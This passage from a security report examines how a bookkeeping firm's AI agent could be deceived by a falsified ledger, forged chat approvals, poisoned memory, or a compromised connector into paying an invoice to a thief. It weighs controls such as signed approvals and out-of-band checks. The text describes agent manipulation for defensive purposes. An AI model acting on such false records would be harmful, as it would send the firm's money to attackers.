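5. Before any payment, the agent's software checks the signature with the public key. If anyone has changed even one digit, the check fails.

An attacker who has only the head of purchasing's chat password, or who controls the chat platform, can't produce a valid signature. The invoice number prevents an attacker from reusing an old approval for a new payment. But the platform can withhold messages, so the agent might never receive one that cancels the approval.

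The signature proves which device approved the text but not that the text is true. If the head of purchasing copies the account number from the altered ledger, the phone will sign the thief's number. The method also fails if the attacker takes over the phone. Firms would have to replace keys when employees lose their phones, and most would need a separate approval app because ordinary workplace chat doesn't offer this kind of signing.

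The Australian Signals Directorate recommends cryptographically signing authorised commands. Sotiropoulos also recommends signing messages, but to stop attackers from impersonating one agent to another.

Requiring a second person to approve large payments protects against one hijacked account or one dishonest employee, but not against a false record if both people look at the same ledger. The approvers also need separate devices with separate security, because a patient attacker may compromise more than one device. At Binance, the attackers gained control of three engineers' computers.

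### What an approver needs to see

People often approve requests without reading them properly. Meta lists a user "blindly confirming" a warning among the ways that a design can fail even when it satisfies the Rule of Two. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) studied similar behavior among web browser users, covering more than 25 million security warnings. Chrome's users continued past 70% of warnings about insecure connections, but only about a quarter of warnings about malware and phishing. Firefox's users continued past about a tenth of malware and phishing warnings. How often people heed a warning therefore depends heavily on its type and design. The percentages don't carry over to the firm, because those users were browsing the web, not paying invoices.

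The number of approval requests probably matters as well. If the finance manager has to approve all 60 payments a week, that is 3,120 requests a year, of which perhaps one is fraudulent. It would be hard to keep looking closely after hundreds of correct payments in a row. If the software asks only about new or changed accounts, the manager might get 36 requests a year, each with a specific reason to check. The Australian Signals Directorate advises that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

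SC Media's *OWASP guides defenders on the new risks posed by AI agents* also describes OWASP's warning that an agent's apparent expertise can lead people to approve harmful actions. Sotiropoulos gives an example from finance. An assistant tells an employee that a supplier payment is safe because "policy requirements were verified", but a false entry in the assistant's memory influenced that verification, and the employee approves a fraudulent payment.

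An approval screen shouldn't rely on the agent's description of what it is doing. For the $48,200 payment, ordinary software could fill in the screen from the request that will go to the bank. The screen would show the account in that request beside the one that, according to the bank, the firm last paid for this supplier. It would also show who, if anyone, had confirmed the change by phone. Without the old account for comparison, even a careful approver couldn't tell that the new one was wrong.

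### Comparing two platforms

The firm might let the agent pay without asking anyone if two platforms agree on the account number. Suppose each platform has a 2% chance of being compromised in a given year. If the two events are independent, the chance of both happening in the same year is

$$0.02 \times 0.02 = 0.0004$$

or 0.04%, which is one year in 2,500. This looks like excellent protection for the price of a second connector.

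But if one login opens both platforms, an attacker who gets it controls both, and the risk stays near 2%. Many companies use a single sign-on account for nearly all their office software, so this is realistic. Vercel's attacker started from one employee's Google Workspace account.

Partial overlap also does a lot of damage. Let $c$ be the yearly chance of a single event that exposes both platforms, such as the theft of an administrator's password. Let $q$ be the chance that either one is compromised on its own in a year without such an event. Then

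$$P(\text{both}) = c + (1 - c)\,q^2$$

Suppose each platform's total risk stays at 2%. If $c$ is 0.5%, the chance of losing both is about 0.52%, or 13 times the chance for independent platforms. If $c$ is 0.1%, the chance is 0.14%, still more than three times the chance for independent platforms. The firm would therefore gain more from separating the logins than from adding a third platform that uses the same login.

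The calculation also treats compromises as accidents. An attacker who controls the ledger and learns that the ledger is checked against a second source will try to take over that source too, and may find its password in the ledger.

The two platforms also need to have obtained the account number separately. If an employee copied it into the ledger from a forged email, the ledger and the mailbox will match. The bookkeeping firm's chat is little help in checking the number because approvals there usually mention the goods and the amount but not the bank account.

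The Australian Signals Directorate recommends confirming critical facts against multiple sources, but doesn't say that the sources should be independent. It also suggests redundant agents that check each other's outputs. This can catch one agent's mistake, but two agents that read the same false record will probably agree.

Even when a comparison works, a mismatch from either platform can block a payment, so an attacker who controls only one can hold up the firm's invoices. With two independent platforms, the chance that at least one is compromised in a year is nearly 4%.

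### Stopping the $48,200 payment

The table shows how each measure alone would affect an attempt to redirect the supplier's payment to a new account. The attacker is an outsider who emails false bank details, a thief who has a stolen login or token, or a controller who has taken over the platform or the connector.

| Measure | Outsider | Thief | Controller | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, short-lived tokens | No effect | Stops many token thieves, but not a stolen login | No effect | Setup, expired tokens |
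| Fixed connector version | No effect | No effect | Stops a malicious update only | Reviewing updates |
| Rule of Two, platforms trusted | Stops, if the agent can't read outside email | No effect | No effect | The agent ignores outside text |
| Payee-name check | Usually stops | Stops, unless the thief also changes the name | Same as for the thief | False alarms |
| Bank limits and delays | Limit the loss | Limit the loss | Limit the loss | Late payments |
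| Signed approval | Stops, if the signer doesn't rely on the email | Stops a forged approval, but not a false ledger number | Same as for the thief | Keys and a separate app |
| Second approver who uses the ledger | Often stops | Stops a forged approval, but not a false ledger number | No effect | Another person's time |
| Confirmed list and phone call | Stops | Stops | Stops | A call for each change |

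The firm should start with the confirmed account list and the phone call, because they work even if the agent is completely deceived. Suppose the thief has replaced the account number, and the finance manager asks the agent to pay. The agent reads the false number, finds a real approval in the chat and calls the payment tool. The tool compares the number with the list, finds no match and holds the payment. The finance manager then sees the old and new accounts side by side and phones the supplier, who hasn't changed banks. The firm pays the old account and now knows that someone has tampered with its ledger.

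This combination leaves two gaps. First, an attacker with both a ledger login and the head of purchasing's chat login could invent a supplier, add an invoice and approve it. The list would flag the new account, but the firm would have no old contract with a phone number to call. Signed approvals would stop this attack, as long as the head of purchasing's phone is secure. Second, an attacker could mark a paid invoice as unpaid, so that the agent pays the right supplier twice. The firm could find the duplicate by comparing the ledger with the bank statement each week, then ask the supplier for a refund.

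Bank limits are still worth having in case someone adds a false entry to the list. Narrow tokens and fixed connector versions reduce the chance that the firm will need any of these checks.

### After a false record gets through

If the firm discovers the fraud after the agent has paid, it should call the bank before investigating further, because the money may soon move to another account. If the payment is only scheduled, the firm can still cancel it. In 2024, the FBI's recovery team got banks to freeze about two-thirds of the $848 million in fraudulent payments that it tried to stop. The FBI chose which cases to pursue, so the share is probably lower for typical losses.

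The firm also has to cut off the attacker. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a standard request that a security tool can send to make the login service revoke all of a user's tokens. The user then has to log in again to get new ones. According to SC Media, OWASP recommends "kill switches" that can revoke a compromised tool or connection everywhere at once. Neither measure reverses changes the attacker has already made.

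To find the remaining damage, the firm has to trace what the agent did with the false information:

1. Estimate when the attacker got in, and choose an earlier date if there is any doubt.
2. List every record and message that the attacker could have changed since then.
3. Find each conversation in which the agent read any of them.
4. Treat everything the agent produced later in those conversations as suspect, including payments, messages, edits and saved notes.
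5. Add the suspect edits, messages and notes to the list from step 2, and repeat until the list stops growing.

This will flag a lot of innocent work, because nobody can be certain which later actions a false record influenced.

The search depends on a log that the firm keeps outside the accounting platform. Someone who controls the platform can put the right account number back after the payment, so the ledger will look correct when the investigator opens it. The log must therefore contain the number the agent received, not just an entry such as "read supplier record". The Australian Signals Directorate recommends logging both the tools an agent used and the information it retrieved, and denying the agent write access to logs. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports that NIST, the US standards institute, is considering how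 logs could trace an action back to the person who delegated the authority for it. That trail would lead from the bad payment to the finance manager, who did nothing wrong, so the firm would still need the record of what the agent read.

The agent's memory needs cleaning too. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency tells government bodies to define the scope, retention, provenance and deletion of what agents remember. The agency cites privacy, but knowing where each note came from would also let the firm delete every note that came from the altered records. Without provenance, the safest choice is to restore a copy of the memory from before the break-in, which also loses any true notes made since.

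NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) recommends verifying and strengthening containment before an agent resumes work. (US government agencies must now use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) For the bookkeeping firm, this means correcting the ledger and checking the connector before restarting the agent, which may otherwise pay the thief again.

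### Where official guidance is silent

The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance comes closest to addressing a compromised trusted source. In one of its scenarios, an attacker takes over a low-risk tool used by a procurement agent and can then change contracts and approve payments without triggering alerts. The logs look legitimate because the agent acted under its own identity. The guidance attributes the compromise to the agent having too many privileges and other agents trusting it too readily. Fewer privileges wouldn't protect a bookkeeping agent that needs its payment tool and receives a false account number. The guidance doesn't cover that case or recommend confirming changed bank details outside the system.

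It does, however, tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A firm that followed this advice strictly wouldn't let an agent pay a $48,200 invoice. That would remove the danger, but the advice doesn't help companies that already let agents make payments.

OWASP's advice has a similar gap. Sotiropoulos's list of key mitigations includes approval for each action, restricted tools and logs that record provenance, all useful here, as well as a warning against trusting instructions or metadata from users and other agents. But it doesn't include an out-of-band check, even though the same presentation uses a fraudulent supplier payment as an example.

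NIST's work on agents is mostly unfinished. NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting access tokens in September. In the draft, NIST had warned that weak protection, validation and revocation of tokens remained a serious risk, according to Biometric Update's *NIST warns token security remains a critical weakness in cloud, federal systems*. KPMG noted when the guidelines were still a draft that advice specific to AI agents would come later. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continues a series of NIST posts on how agents should identify themselves and get permission to act. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists planned sets of security controls for single agents and for groups of agents, but NIST had published neither set as of 20 October 2026. In November, NIST (2026) announced that a draft classification of attacks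 on agents and ways to mitigate them is open for comment until 18 December.

The incident guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA covers significant actions that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take. It doesn't cover an agent that obeys a thief's forged message, because an adversary directed that action. It also doesn't clearly cover an agent that pays an invoice to a false account number, because the finance manager told it to pay the invoice.
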